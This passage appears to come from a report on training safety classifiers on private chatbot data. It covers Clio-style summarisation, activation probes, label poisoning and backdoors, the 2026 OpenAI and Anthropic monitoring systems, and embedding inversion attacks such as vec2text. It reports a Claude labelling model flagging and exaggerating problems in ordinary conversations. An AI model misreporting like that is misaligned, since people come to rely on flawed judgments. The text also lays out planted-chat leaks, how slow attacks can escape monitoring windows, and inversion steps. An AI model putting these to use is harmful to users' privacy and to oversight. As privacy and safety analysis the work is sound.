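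The 5.3-bit limit applies to the average label, and a rare label carries more information. If one message in 2,000 gets the label for suicidal thoughts, roughly the rate OpenAI estimated, that label rules out 1,999 of every 2,000 messages and carries about 11 bits.

Small features also add up. If Ruth sends 20 messages a day for a month and the provider keeps a label for each under her account, the 600 labels can together hold up to about 3,200 bits of information. Someone reading them in order could follow her state of mind from day to day.

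### Clio turns conversations into summaries

The practice of summarising chatbot conversations in layers, so that analysts can study them without reading them, goes back to a system that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A language model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wants done, leaving out private details.
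2. An embedding model converts the answers into numbers, and an algorithm called k-means groups the answers whose numbers are close together.
3. The system discards any group that contains too few accounts or conversations.
4. A language model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and summary, again leaving out private details.
5. Another model checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information.

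Analysts see only the groups that survive the last step. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

To test accuracy, the team generated 19,476 synthetic conversations on known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the correct category out of 20, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second synthetic set about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, accuracy fell to 84%, partly because the models were evasive about such material. The team also read 200 real conversations, half of which safety systems had flagged, and judged 96% of the summaries accurate.

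An automated auditor checked 5,000 conversations at each stage for private information. It found some in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the individual summaries and none of the group summaries. The auditor was correct on 98% of 1,237 test examples, but a model may miss the same details that another model failed to remove.

The middle figure, 1.5%, matters most for training data. A classifier learns from individual examples, so a provider that trained on Clio's summaries would have to use them before the grouping step that removed the last private details. At that rate, a million summaries would include 15,000 with private information.

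Anthropic loosens Clio's privacy protections when it uses the system to look for abuse. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* says employees have no access to raw conversations. In abuse searches, however, Anthropic turns off the minimum group sizes and the final audit, and links results to individual accounts. Its authorised reviewers found a network of accounts generating search-engine spam this way, although no single conversation broke the rules.

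Clio can also reveal a classifier's mistakes. Tamkin and colleagues had a model score conversations for harmfulness, then compared each group's scores with how often Anthropic's classifiers flagged conversations in that group. The classifiers had wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Developers can use such a comparison to decide which examples to collect next, though it assumes that the scoring model is right.

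*Urania* (2025), by Google researchers, presents a system similar to Clio but replaces Clio's instructions to omit private details with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what is released. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, applied this approach to 2.1 million conversations in which people asked Google's Gemini chatbot to create or edit images. A model answered 21 yes-or-no questions about each conversation, such as whether the user wanted a person removed from a picture. The researchers saw only summaries and percentages for groups of at least 50 conversations, not the prompts or images.

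Anthropic renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights" and let three outside research groups use it, according to its *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*. Each group received results from about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from those results and failed.

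The specialists worked only from the results and did not plant conversations in the system. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) found in *CLIOPATRA* that planted chats could make a local copy of Clio reveal the medical history in up to 65% of synthetic target chats, and that automated auditing missed major leaks. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult for the reward. Annamalai and colleagues reply that giving outsiders access and publishing the results create both the opportunity and the motive for an attack.

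### Probes work on a model's activations

A probe is a small classifier trained on the activations of a larger model. The chatbot produces activations anyway when it answers, so a probe adds very little computation. In the simplest kind, training assigns a weight to each number in the activations. The probe multiplies the numbers by their weights, adds the results to get a score for each token, and averages the scores over the whole text.

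Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using only 3,175 prompts. Security experts had selected and labelled 1,928 short attack requests. Another 41 prompts were attacks spread over several turns, and the remaining 1,206 were harmless, including real traffic with personal details removed. The team ran each prompt through the model and trained the probes on the activations from a layer halfway through it.

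The simplest probe averages token scores over the whole prompt. If ten consecutive tokens in a 10,000-token prompt score 5 and the rest score 0, the average is only 0.005, so this probe missed 99% of attacks hidden in long prompts. The team's chosen design uses the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens, which would be 5 in this example, and it missed 3%.

The chosen probe's overall error was 2.64%, on a measure that counts a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model instructed to do the same job, scored 2.04% at more than 10,000 times the cost. Letting the probe decide clear cases and sending the uncertain 8% to Flash gave a lower error than either alone, though the margins of error were wide. The probe did much worse on attacks that a model had rewritten as stories, missing 42% of them. Google has since used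 these findings to put probes into Gemini.

Anthropic uses probes in a similar way. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that screens every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. In a trial on real traffic, the combined system flagged 0.05% of conversations and used less than a fortieth of the compute an earlier version needed.

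The two teams disagree about whether to store activations. Kramár and colleagues recommend saving them to disk, so that developers can try new probe designs without running Gemini again. They report that Anthropic's researchers recommend recomputing activations during training, because their probes draw on many layers and the stored files would be much larger. Saving activations would let a provider delete Ruth's message as soon as they were on disk, while recomputing them requires the provider to keep the message for as long as it wants to train on it.

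Saved activations become unusable sooner than other features because each model represents text internally in its own way. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), which tested 768 probes, found that small numerical differences between training and use, such as those caused by rounding, did no harm to probes on prompts. But if the provider replaces the chatbot, the old activations won't work with the new model, and computing new ones would require the deleted text. Embeddings last longer because the provider can keep running the same embedding model whichever chatbot it offers.

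A probe may also adapt poorly when a policy changes. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) reports that activation scores reflect general risk more than whether a text breaks a particular written rule. If a provider began to allow frank discussion of past self-harm, a probe might keep flagging it because the subject would still score as risky.

### Labelling what nobody may read

In Ruth's example, a labelling model inside the TEE classifies her message as being about self-harm. To check whether the model applies the written policy correctly, the provider needs a smaller set of records that people may read.

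For example, the provider might ask users for permission to show their messages to trained reviewers, and 600 might agree. Clinicians label those 600 messages. The provider uses half of them to improve the labelling model and the other half to test it, because a model can do well on examples it has already seen and still fail on new ones. The improved model then labels the millions of messages that nobody reads.

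Krause and Chang's study suggests that a few hundred expert labels can be enough, if the developers choose the examples well. Their method has five steps:

1. A language model labels a large collection of advertisements as, say, clickbait or harmless.
2. A program groups the ads within each label by similarity and looks for places where a clickbait group overlaps with a harmless one.
3. In each overlap, it picks pairs of ads that are very similar but have different labels, since the model is probably wrong about one of them.
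4. Experts label those pairs. Some of their labels go into training the model, and the rest go into testing it.
5. The team repeats the process until the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other, or stops improving.

The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. If two people each flag 5% of ads at random, they agree on 90.5% of them, mostly because both leave the same ads unflagged. If they actually agree on 96%, kappa is 0.055 divided by 0.095, only about 0.58.

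The researchers trained two small versions of Gemini on about 100,000 labels from crowd workers, and then on 250 to 450 labels from experts. The table gives each model's agreement with experts.

| Model and task | 100,000 crowd labels | 250–450 expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters, easier task | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 1.8 billion parameters, harder task | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, easier task | 0.36 | 0.56 |
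| 3.25 billion parameters, harder task | 0.23 | 0.38 |

The smaller model did about as well with far fewer labels, and the larger one did much better. Neither came close to the experts, whose agreement with each other was 0.81 on the easier task and 0.78 on the harder one.

In these experiments the number of labels fell by a factor of about 220 to 400. The 10,000 in the title refers to larger models that Google uses in production, for which Krause and Chang give no detailed results. Experts also replaced crowd workers, whose agreement with them was only 0.59 and 0.41, and the share of violating ads rose from about 5% to 40%. Because of these changes, it is unclear how much of the gain came from choosing better examples. Krause and Chang say the method reliably beats crowd labels only when the experts' agreement is above about 0.8.

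Google's experts could read any ad that the program selected, but the private messages most useful for training a self-harm classifier may come from people who never agreed to have them reviewed. The program could look for similar messages among the 600 whose senders did consent, but people in distress may be less willing to take part, and the set may contain few borderline cases.

### Mistakes and planted records

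A labelling model that misapplies its instructions can mislabel thousands of records in the same way. Anthropic ran into this problem when outside researchers wrote questions for Claude to answer about conversations they could not read. When asked what was wrong with a conversation, Claude reported a problem even if the conversation was ordinary. It also tended to exaggerate, and could describe legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic withdrew all the answers to one of the Oxford team's questions because it strongly suspected that a badly worded prompt had made them misleading.

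Anthropic now advises researchers to include an answer such as "nothing notable". It also warns that Clio's published accuracy figures apply to conversation topics, and that the original study did not validate Clio's judgments of users' emotional states. A self-harm classifier depends on judgments about emotional states.

Trial runs on public data catch some of these errors. The three groups first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where they could check each answer against the text. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's conversations. Anthropic's staff also read every group summary before releasing it, which can expose an odd category but not an individual mistake.

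Some wrong records may be deliberate, because anyone who can send messages to a chatbot can influence a classifier that learns from those messages. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed that planted records can badly skew a safety classifier's decisions even when they make up only 1% of its training set.

*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes between attacks that reverse labels, which reduce accuracy generally, and backdoors, which cause errors only when a text contains a particular trigger. A backdoor is harder to notice because the classifier still does well on ordinary tests. The survey lists defences such as removing suspicious examples before training and using a small, trusted set of examples to look for a backdoor afterwards.

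A provider can run several such checks without opening anyone's messages. Every day, it can send invented messages with known correct labels through the labelling program. This would reveal a faulty update, but only if the fault affects the kinds of message that someone thought to invent. The provider can also have two different models label each record and release only how often they disagree, though both may make the same mistake. Finally, it can search the embeddings for large batches of nearly identical records, which may come from an attacker or from thousands of people quoting the same song.

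Another option is to limit how many records each account contributes. In Ruth's example, the feature program would have to apply the limit inside the TEE, because the output gate replaces her account code with a random number. An attacker with many accounts could still get around the limit.

Expert review of consented records is the most direct way to check the labels, but small samples can miss rare problems. If 1% of all labels are wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong label. If 0.1% are wrong, the chance falls to 26%. These figures assume that the consented records are representative of all records. An attacker can refuse consent, and reviewers will then never see the record the attacker planted. To find it by reading, the provider would have to open messages from people who had not agreed to that.

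## What do OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems do, and can they supply training data?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a system that searches business customers' prompts and responses for misuse without letting the AI company's staff read them. Like the program that processed Ruth's message, these systems decrypt and read content automatically, but they supply almost no training data. Anthropic reportedly doesn't train models or classifiers on the content, and OpenAI's standard contract forbids using it to develop or improve services unless the customer agrees. Labelled examples have to come from elsewhere, mainly from customers who choose to share a case and from people who use the consumer chatbots.

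### The dispute over data retention

Businesses that handle sensitive information often negotiate zero data retention (ZDR), under which an AI provider does not keep a customer's prompts and responses after processing them. Automated checks can still screen each request as it arrives but can't compare it with earlier requests.

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic ended this arrangement for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Claude Fable 5, which was generally available, and Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners could use. Prompts and responses for both models had to be stored for at least 30 days, even when customers used them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic wanted to detect espionage and data extortion campaigns, which may be visible only across many requests. Nothing changed for consumers because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

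The rule was hardest on companies that had promised their own clients confidentiality. Forrester warned in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* that using either model would void a negotiated zero-retention agreement for that traffic, with no way to opt out. A bank would have had to tell its customers that another company was holding their data, and rewrite its contracts with them. Other firms work under rules about who may see privileged legal files or drug-safety reports. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on private questions, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 to avoid exposing those questions, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*.

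In *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Metz cites a company report in which Anthropic expected that customers who were used to zero retention would dislike the rule, and warned of a threat to its business if competitors did not follow.

OpenAI did not follow Anthropic in requiring data logs. On 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), which looks for patterns across related requests. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI believed this would let it safely offer its most advanced models to businesses without keeping their data. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* quotes Aleah Houze of OpenAI explaining that requests need to be compared because those that look like ordinary research individually may together suggest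 an attempted cyberattack.

Anthropic announced its own answer, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September, after consulting more than 100 customers. EFS kept the 30-day retention requirement but let customers store the data in their own cloud accounts. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, with no retention. By Anthropic's own reasoning, their traffic then went without the monitoring that the June rule was meant to allow.

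OpenAI began rolling out PSP in September, and Anthropic opened a public beta of EFS on 23 November. Two days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a small test of Private Inference, which is meant to hide customers' content from OpenAI even while a model is processing it.

### Where the content goes

The table compares the arrangements for stored content. The OpenAI rows draw on OpenAI's August preview and developer documentation, not on the technical white paper the documentation cites. Anthropic announced the outline of EFS, but the details of the beta come from press reports.

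| Arrangement | Where content sits | Who holds the keys | What reads it for safety | What the provider's staff receive | Who investigates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | With Anthropic or the cloud company | The same, unless the customer adds its own | Anthropic's automated systems | Flagged conversations, for approved reviewers | Approved reviewers |
| OpenAI: ZDR with PSP | Storage the customer controls | Customer | OpenAI's automated systems | Category and severity of an alert | Customer |
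| OpenAI: Private Retention with PSP | OpenAI's infrastructure | Customer, under the August plan | OpenAI's automated systems | Category and severity, unless the law requires human review | Customer |
| OpenAI: Safety Retention | OpenAI's infrastructure | OpenAI, in effect, since its staff may read flagged content | OpenAI's classifiers | Flagged content | OpenAI's reviewers |
| Anthropic's EFS | Customer's cloud account | Customer | Anthropic's software, run on some platforms by the cloud company | An alert and monitoring metadata | Customer |

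### OpenAI's three arrangements

Businesses connect their software to OpenAI's models through an interface called the API. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API traffic for up to 30 days to look for abuse. A customer approved for zero data retention (ZDR) can keep its content out of those logs. OpenAI's documentation describes three arrangements that add to or override this.

ZDR with Private Safety Processing requires the customer to set up its own storage. OpenAI's systems read the content there and send the customer a full alert if they find a suspicious pattern. OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity, but they can use these to decide whether to act against the account.

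If a hospital hires a security company to break into its network, the company's requests resemble a real attack, so PSP might raise a severe alert. OpenAI's staff can't read the contract that authorises the test, even if the company pasted it into a prompt, so they have to judge from the alert alone or wait for the company to explain. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that OpenAI had given little detail on how it would handle such false alarms.

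Under Private Retention with Private Safety Processing, formerly called Eyes Off, content is stored in encrypted logs on infrastructure that OpenAI manages. People may review it only if the law requires them to. OpenAI can move a ZDR customer to this arrangement for particular models by giving written notice. For at least two of its API services, OpenAI may retain flagged content and a sample of requests for automated review. In August, OpenAI said it was developing storage of this kind with keys that the customer would control and that OpenAI staff would have no copy of. The documentation's short description of Private Retention mentions encryption but not who holds the keys, and customers would need to find out who holds them before relying on it.

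Under an exception called Safety Retention, OpenAI can withdraw a customer's ZDR for a specific model by notifying the customer, if it considers this reasonably necessary for investigating or preventing "severe risk activity". OpenAI may then keep content that its classifiers flag, and its staff may read it.

ZDR also has smaller exceptions. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child abuse. It may also keep encrypted "key/value tensors" on its graphics processors for up to 24 hours to answer repeated prompts faster. The *OpenPcc* prototype erases cached values of this kind so that nobody can reconstruct prompts from them. OpenAI may therefore hold a detailed derived feature of a ZDR customer's prompt for up to a day after discarding the text.

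### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards finds a thief

Suppose someone steals a bank's login for Claude and spreads an attack over 40 requests in two weeks. With the beta of EFS, this would happen:

1. Claude receives each request, and the existing safeguards check it separately. None looks alarming enough to block.
2. The prompt and response go to the bank's own cloud storage, encrypted under the bank's key. Anthropic promptly deletes its temporary copy.
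3. Monitoring software scans the stored conversations from time to time and looks for patterns across them. Jon Turow, who leads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Metz that these would be "occasional 15-minute scans".
4. The software notices that the 40 requests belong together and opens a Safety Case. This report gives the category of harm, the status of the case and the identification numbers of the suspicious transcripts, but no text from them.
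5. The bank's security team looks up those transcripts, decides what happened and reports back to Anthropic, which has received its own alert but cannot open the transcripts.

Most of these details come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* and Abdullahi's *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud company runs the software that monitors customers' conversations, and the data never leaves the cloud company's environment. Anthropic wrote this software but no longer operates it for those customers.

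EFS also means that a team that previously left misuse detection to Anthropic must now staff a queue of alerts, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out. Many banks prefer this, because their own reviewers already have clearance to see the material. A customer must sign up separately to use its own storage, to use its own keys and to have fully automated review.

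Attackers who work slowly may still avoid detection. Anthropic said in September that the software would analyse a rolling window of traffic, but did not say how long the window would be. If it were 30 days, an attacker who took ten steps, four days apart, would never have more than eight of them in the window. A longer window would catch more, but the customer would have to store confidential text for longer.

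### Private Inference protects a different moment

PSP and EFS control who can read the stored copy of a conversation. OpenAI's Private Inference is meant to protect the prompt before that copy exists, while the model is processing it, by running the model in an isolated hardware environment like the TEEs described earlier.

*OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), a Russian news report, describes the November release as a closed alpha test for a small group of companies. It says OpenAI groups Private Inference with PSP under the name Private Intelligence and is preparing more computing capacity to expand it. The Chinese outlet IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* adds that OpenAI had not disclosed the technical method, the launch date or the price. Without knowing the method, outsiders cannot tell which of the hardware attacks described earlier would work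 against the system, or whether customers can check for themselves which program is running.

Private Inference can't replace misuse detection. If OpenAI can't read prompts during processing, its safety classifiers have to run inside the protected environment too, or customers have to accept monitoring somewhere else. That is why *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on such systems, lists abuse monitoring among the things users still have to trust, along with the hardware manufacturer and outside network operators.

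### Do the terms allow training?

A provider can use an existing classifier to check the bank's transcripts for misuse without changing the classifier's weights. If the provider trained on the transcripts, their influence would remain in a classifier that it uses for everyone, even after the bank deleted them. A customer might reasonably allow its transcripts to be checked but not used for training.

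Anthropic's promises about training on customer data have become more specific. According to Forrester, the company said in June that it would not use the retained data to train new Claude models or for any purpose unrelated to safety. That does not clearly rule out training a safety classifier, which need not be a new Claude model and serves a safety purpose. In September, Anthropic said more broadly that it had never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission and never would. Help Net Security reports that, in the November beta, EFS customers' content will not be used to train models or classifiers. A customer that leaves its data with Anthropic has only the September statement, which does not mention classifiers.

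OpenAI's position is less explicit. Its standard contract with businesses, the OpenAI Services Agreement, allows the company to use customers' content to provide the service, obey the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse, but forbids using it to "develop or improve the Services" unless the customer agrees. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks such documents, recorded the same wording in July 2026.

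The clause does not mention classifiers, and a lawyer could argue it either way. Using customer data to train a classifier could count as preventing abuse, which the contract permits, or as improving the service that the classifier is part of, which the contract forbids without consent. The second reading seems stronger, because the first would let OpenAI train almost anything that it could describe as preventing abuse. OpenAI's developer documentation also supports the second reading. It states that OpenAI does not use data sent to the API to train or improve its models unless the customer opts in, and a classifier is a model.

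The agreement for US government customers is clearer because it also forbids OpenAI "to train any models" on their content, except solely for the customer's benefit, such as fine-tuning a model for that customer. A company that wants the same certainty could ask for this wording.

The technology would allow training, but contracts prevent it. The monitoring software already decrypts and scores each record. To produce training data, it would only need to compute an embedding too and send it, with the score, to a feature store like the one in Ruth's example. Customers rely on the provider not to add that output, and they could detect it only if they could inspect everything the software sends out.

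### Where labelled examples can come from

The most useful examples may come from customers who dispute an alert. Under PSP, a customer can choose to share information with OpenAI to appeal or to clarify what it was doing. If the security company sent the transcripts of its hospital test and proof that the hospital had agreed to it, OpenAI would have the text of a difficult case and good evidence that the right label was "harmless". Such cases are hard to invent because a realistic test of a hospital's network includes many details an outsider would not think of.

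Appeals are a biased sample, however. Customers have reason to contest false alarms but little reason to send in attacks the system caught correctly. A classifier trained mainly on appeals would get many harmless examples that look dangerous and few dangerous ones, so it might become too lenient. Appeals also omit attacks the software missed, because a missed attack produces no alert to dispute.

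Customers can correct some of this by sharing confirmed attacks. OpenAI says customers may send content to support an investigation into verified abuse, and a bank whose login was stolen might be glad to do so. But a customer that shares a transcript for an appeal or investigation has not clearly agreed to its use in training. The provider should ask for that permission separately, and the request should not affect the outcome of the appeal.

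Anthropic also gets reports back from security teams about the cases they have reviewed. Suppose these reports include whether each alert was right. If customers judged 100 of the 400 cases in one category to be real attacks, Anthropic would know that its precision in that category was 25%. If most of the false alarms had low scores, it could raise the score needed to open a case. It could not train a text classifier this way, because it would have the labels without the text. It also would not learn anything about recall. A contract ought to specify whether the promise not to train classifiers also rules out adjusting a threshold.

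OpenAI and Anthropic could also ask some customers for permission to train on their data where it is stored. A bank could let a training program run inside its cloud account, much as the Australian police let researchers' code run on images that the researchers could not see. The bank's staff would label the examples and check the trained classifier before releasing it. Neither company has announced such an arrangement, and one bank would see too few attacks to train a good classifier on its own.

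Consumer use provides far more conversations than appeals do. OpenAI's terms for individuals let it use their content to develop and improve its services. The Next Web reports that PSP does not cover consumer versions of ChatGPT.

Anthropic's consumer policy lets people opt out of training. But according to the version ConductAtlas recorded in May 2026, Anthropic will still use conversations flagged for safety review to improve its ability to detect harmful content. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* said more plainly that this could include training models for its Trust and Safety team. That policy does not apply when Anthropic processes personal data on behalf of a commercial customer.

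If Ruth wrote her message to Claude from a personal account, a self-harm classifier would probably flag it, and Anthropic could then use it to improve detection even if she had opted out of training. If she sent the same message to a counselling charity's chatbot that ran on Claude under a business contract, Anthropic would need the charity's permission to train on it. On personal accounts, the opt-out therefore gives the least protection to the conversations people are most likely to want kept private.

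Consumer conversations are also more useful for training some classifiers than others. They contain many indirect expressions of distress, which invented examples tend to miss. But they are little help in recognizing when someone is using a bank's stolen login, because no consumer account resembles a bank's. Providers depend on businesses for that data, and their new systems are designed to keep providers from accessing those businesses' content.

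### The provider's software still reads the content

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* makes the most direct objection to both systems: they hide a conversation from the company's employees but not from its software, which must decrypt the text to scan it. Moving the conversation to a bank's own storage account changes who holds it, but the company's software must still decrypt it.

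The companies do not dispute this. Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, described the monitoring as "done via automated systems we provide to you". OpenAI's promise also covers its staff but not its systems. The companies reply that customers should care most about whether people read the data and who has custody of it. Wells Fargo's head of information security accepts that distinction, saying the bank keeps custody of its data while Anthropic operates the detection.

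Tetali argues that encryption, confidential computing and attestation can give strong guarantees about how a system accesses and processes data, so that customers need not rely on policy alone. These would be good safeguards if customers could use them. A bank, for example, could release its key only after an attestation showed that the system was running a version of the software its own engineers had examined. But neither OpenAI's August preview nor Anthropic's September announcement describes a way for customers to inspect the monitoring software or approve its updates, and the DeepLearning.AI article noted that neither company had published an independent audit.

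EFS customers can keep audit logs of access to their storage. A bank's log would show that the software opened a transcript at 2 a.m., but not what it was looking for. If an update made the software search for mentions of a rival AI company as well as for attacks, the log entries could look the same. The bank would have to examine the code, or the alerts that leave its account, to notice the change.

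Logs are better protected from demands made of the provider when the customer stores them. In a copyright case brought by *The New York Times*, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said the order did not affect zero data retention (ZDR) customers because it had never kept their data. Neither company has addressed whether a court could obtain logs from a customer's servers in a lawsuit against the provider.

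The customer has a new store of records to protect. A bank with ordinary ZDR may have kept no complete copy of its employees' conversations with Claude. To use Fable 5.1 under EFS, it must keep 30 days of them, and an intruder in its cloud account or an opponent in a lawsuit could try to get those records directly from the bank.

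## How much of a record can be recovered from its stored features?

An intruder who copies the feature store in Ruth's example gets only rows of numbers and labels, not the messages themselves. For short messages, the numbers can be nearly as revealing as the text. Researchers have reconstructed almost half of a set of short health-related prompts from embeddings produced by a commercial OpenAI model. Long texts are much harder to reconstruct, and success also depends on what else the attacker has. But an attacker who can't reconstruct a sentence may still learn what it was about or who wrote it.

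### Guess, compare, correct

The best-known inversion attack is vec2text, which Morris and colleagues introduced in 2023. It exploits the fact that anyone who can run the embedding model can check a guess. Suppose an attacker has stolen the embedding of Ruth's second message, "I stopped taking my tablets in March and my sister still doesn't know." The attack would go roughly like this:

1. A language model called the inverter turns the stolen embedding into a first guess, such as "I quit my medication this spring and my family has no idea."
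2. The attacker runs the guess through the embedding model that the provider used.
3. Another language model, the corrector, receives the stolen embedding, the guess's embedding, the difference between them and the words of the guess. It writes a better guess, perhaps "I stopped taking my pills in March and my sister has no idea."
4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 until the guesses' embeddings stop getting closer to the stolen one.

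The attacker embeds millions of public texts and trains the inverter and the corrector on the resulting pairs of texts and embeddings. The attacker therefore needs the stored embeddings, a way to run the embedding model, and training text that resembles the stolen messages, but doesn't need to know how the embedding model works internally.

Most of the attack's accuracy comes from the corrections. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeated the original experiment on 1,000 passages of 32 tokens from the collection used to train the attack. None of the first guesses was exactly right, but 59% were after 50 rounds of correction. When the attack also kept several candidate sentences at each round, the figure rose to 94%, slightly above the 92% that Morris and colleagues had reported.

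A provider that uses a commercial embedding model can't stop attackers from testing guesses, because anyone can buy access to the model. A provider with its own model could run it only inside a TEE and limit who may send it text. This would protect against an outsider who had stolen only the embeddings, but not against an engineer with permission to run the model.

### Inverting newer commercial models

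In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tested vec2text on three embedding models. GTR-base is an older open model that produces 768 numbers per text. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small produces 1,536, and Mistral's mistral-embed produces 1,024. For each model, the researchers trained an inverter and a corrector on about 8.8 million short web passages. Training the pair for OpenAI's model took about 62 hours on five graphics cards, which a small criminal group could manage.

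They then attacked 800 texts in each of five categories. All the texts had 60 to 80 characters, so that differences in length would not distort the comparison. They took the general and health-related instructions from a public collection of user instructions, using keywords such as "symptom" and "doctor" to find the health-related ones. A language model paraphrased the general instructions to make a third category. The table shows how often the attack recovered the whole text, ignoring capitalization and white space.

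| Category | GTR-base | mistral-embed | text-embedding-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8% | 31.6% | 47.4% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 18.5% | 24.5% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1% | 12.6% | 19.8% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 9.9% | 14.4% |
| Short code snippets | 6.0% | 7.0% | 9.8% |

Many of the failed reconstructions were close to the original text. Elaasar and Lopes also calculated BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words in context. It was at least 87 out of 100 for every model and every kind of prose, and 97.9 for OpenAI's model on health-related instructions. But an attack can score highly without recovering the sensitive details. For example, "I stopped taking my tablets in May" is close in meaning to what Ruth wrote, but it has the wrong month. The study did not measure how often the attack recovered names, numbers or personal facts.

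The 47.4% figure can't be taken as an attacker's chance of recovering Ruth's second message, even though that message has 70 characters and concerns her health. Many health-related instructions may follow a pattern such as "What are the symptoms of...", which a language model can complete from a few clues. Elaasar and Lopes caution that their results do not extend to clinical notes or patient records. They also ran no control with shuffled or missing embeddings, so it is unknown how much of each text the attack's language model would have guessed without the correct embeddings.

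The study used only English texts, trained each attack once, and reported no margins of error. With 800 texts, sampling error alone would be about 3.5 percentage points either way on the 47.4% figure, and retraining the attack might add further variation. The ranking of the three models could also change under another attack, so the results are a poor reason to choose Mistral over OpenAI.

A more thorough attack could exceed 47.4%. This one made at most five rounds of corrections and followed one candidate at a time, whereas Seputis and colleagues got their best result with 50 rounds and several candidates. The extra computing would be feasible for an attacker interested in one person.

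### Long texts and passwords

An embedding has the same number of values whether the text has ten words or a hundred, so longer texts tend to lose more detail. Seputis and colleagues compared recovered texts with the originals using BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 based on how many short word sequences two texts share. Quora questions, which averaged 16 tokens, scored 0.95. Web passages of about 72 tokens scored 0.58, and news articles cut off at 128 tokens scored 0.08. Length explains only part of this drop, because the collections also differ in subject and the attack had been trained on web passages.

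Even the news reconstructions shared some words with the originals, scoring 36 out of 100 on a measure that ignores word order. An attacker couldn't reliably quote a message from a reconstruction like that, but might be able to identify its subject. If the provider embedded Ruth's whole conversation as one list of numbers, an attacker would probably recover less of her wording than if it embedded each message separately. But the single embedding would also hold less information about the one sentence that a self-harm classifier has to detect.

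The attack works best on texts of the length it was trained for. A version trained on texts of up to 128 tokens scored 0.43 on 32-token passages, while Morris and colleagues had reported 0.83 with a version trained for 32 tokens. An attacker facing messages of many lengths would have to train several versions.

Passwords can sometimes be recovered from their embeddings, even when they have no meaning that would help a language model guess them from context. Seputis and colleagues tested this with 1,000 leaked passwords at each of three levels of strength. The attack recovered 36% of the easy ones, such as "mafia4", 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones from an older OpenAI embedding model. It recovered none from GTR-base, and the researchers could not explain why. They embedded each password alone, so the test doesn't show how often the attack would recover one from the middle of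 a sentence.

### Attacks that need less access

Later attacks require less preparation. *Embedding Inversion Attack* (2026) compares several of these attacks by what the attacker needs. With ALGEN, the attacker trains a text generator for their own embedding model, then uses a small number of leaked embeddings to learn how to convert the provider's embeddings to theirs. Zero2Text uses an ordinary language model to propose sentences instead of training a generator, and improves its conversion between the two embedding models as it tests each sentence.

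Both attacks still require sending text to the provider's embedding model. The review *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) mentions another attack for people who can't do that. Vec2vec doesn't require this access either, and it works even when the attacker doesn't know which model produced the embeddings and has none of the corresponding text.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, describe how it works. Two embedding models may give the same sentence completely different numbers, but both place sentences with similar meanings close together. The overall arrangement is therefore similar, much as two maps of one city have the same pattern of streets even if one is upside down. The attacker embeds some public text with a model of their own and trains a translator between the two collections. The training has three main requirements:

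- Translated embeddings must be hard to distinguish from genuine ones.
- An embedding translated into the other model's numbers and back must return to nearly where it started.
- Embeddings that were close together before translation must still be close together afterwards.

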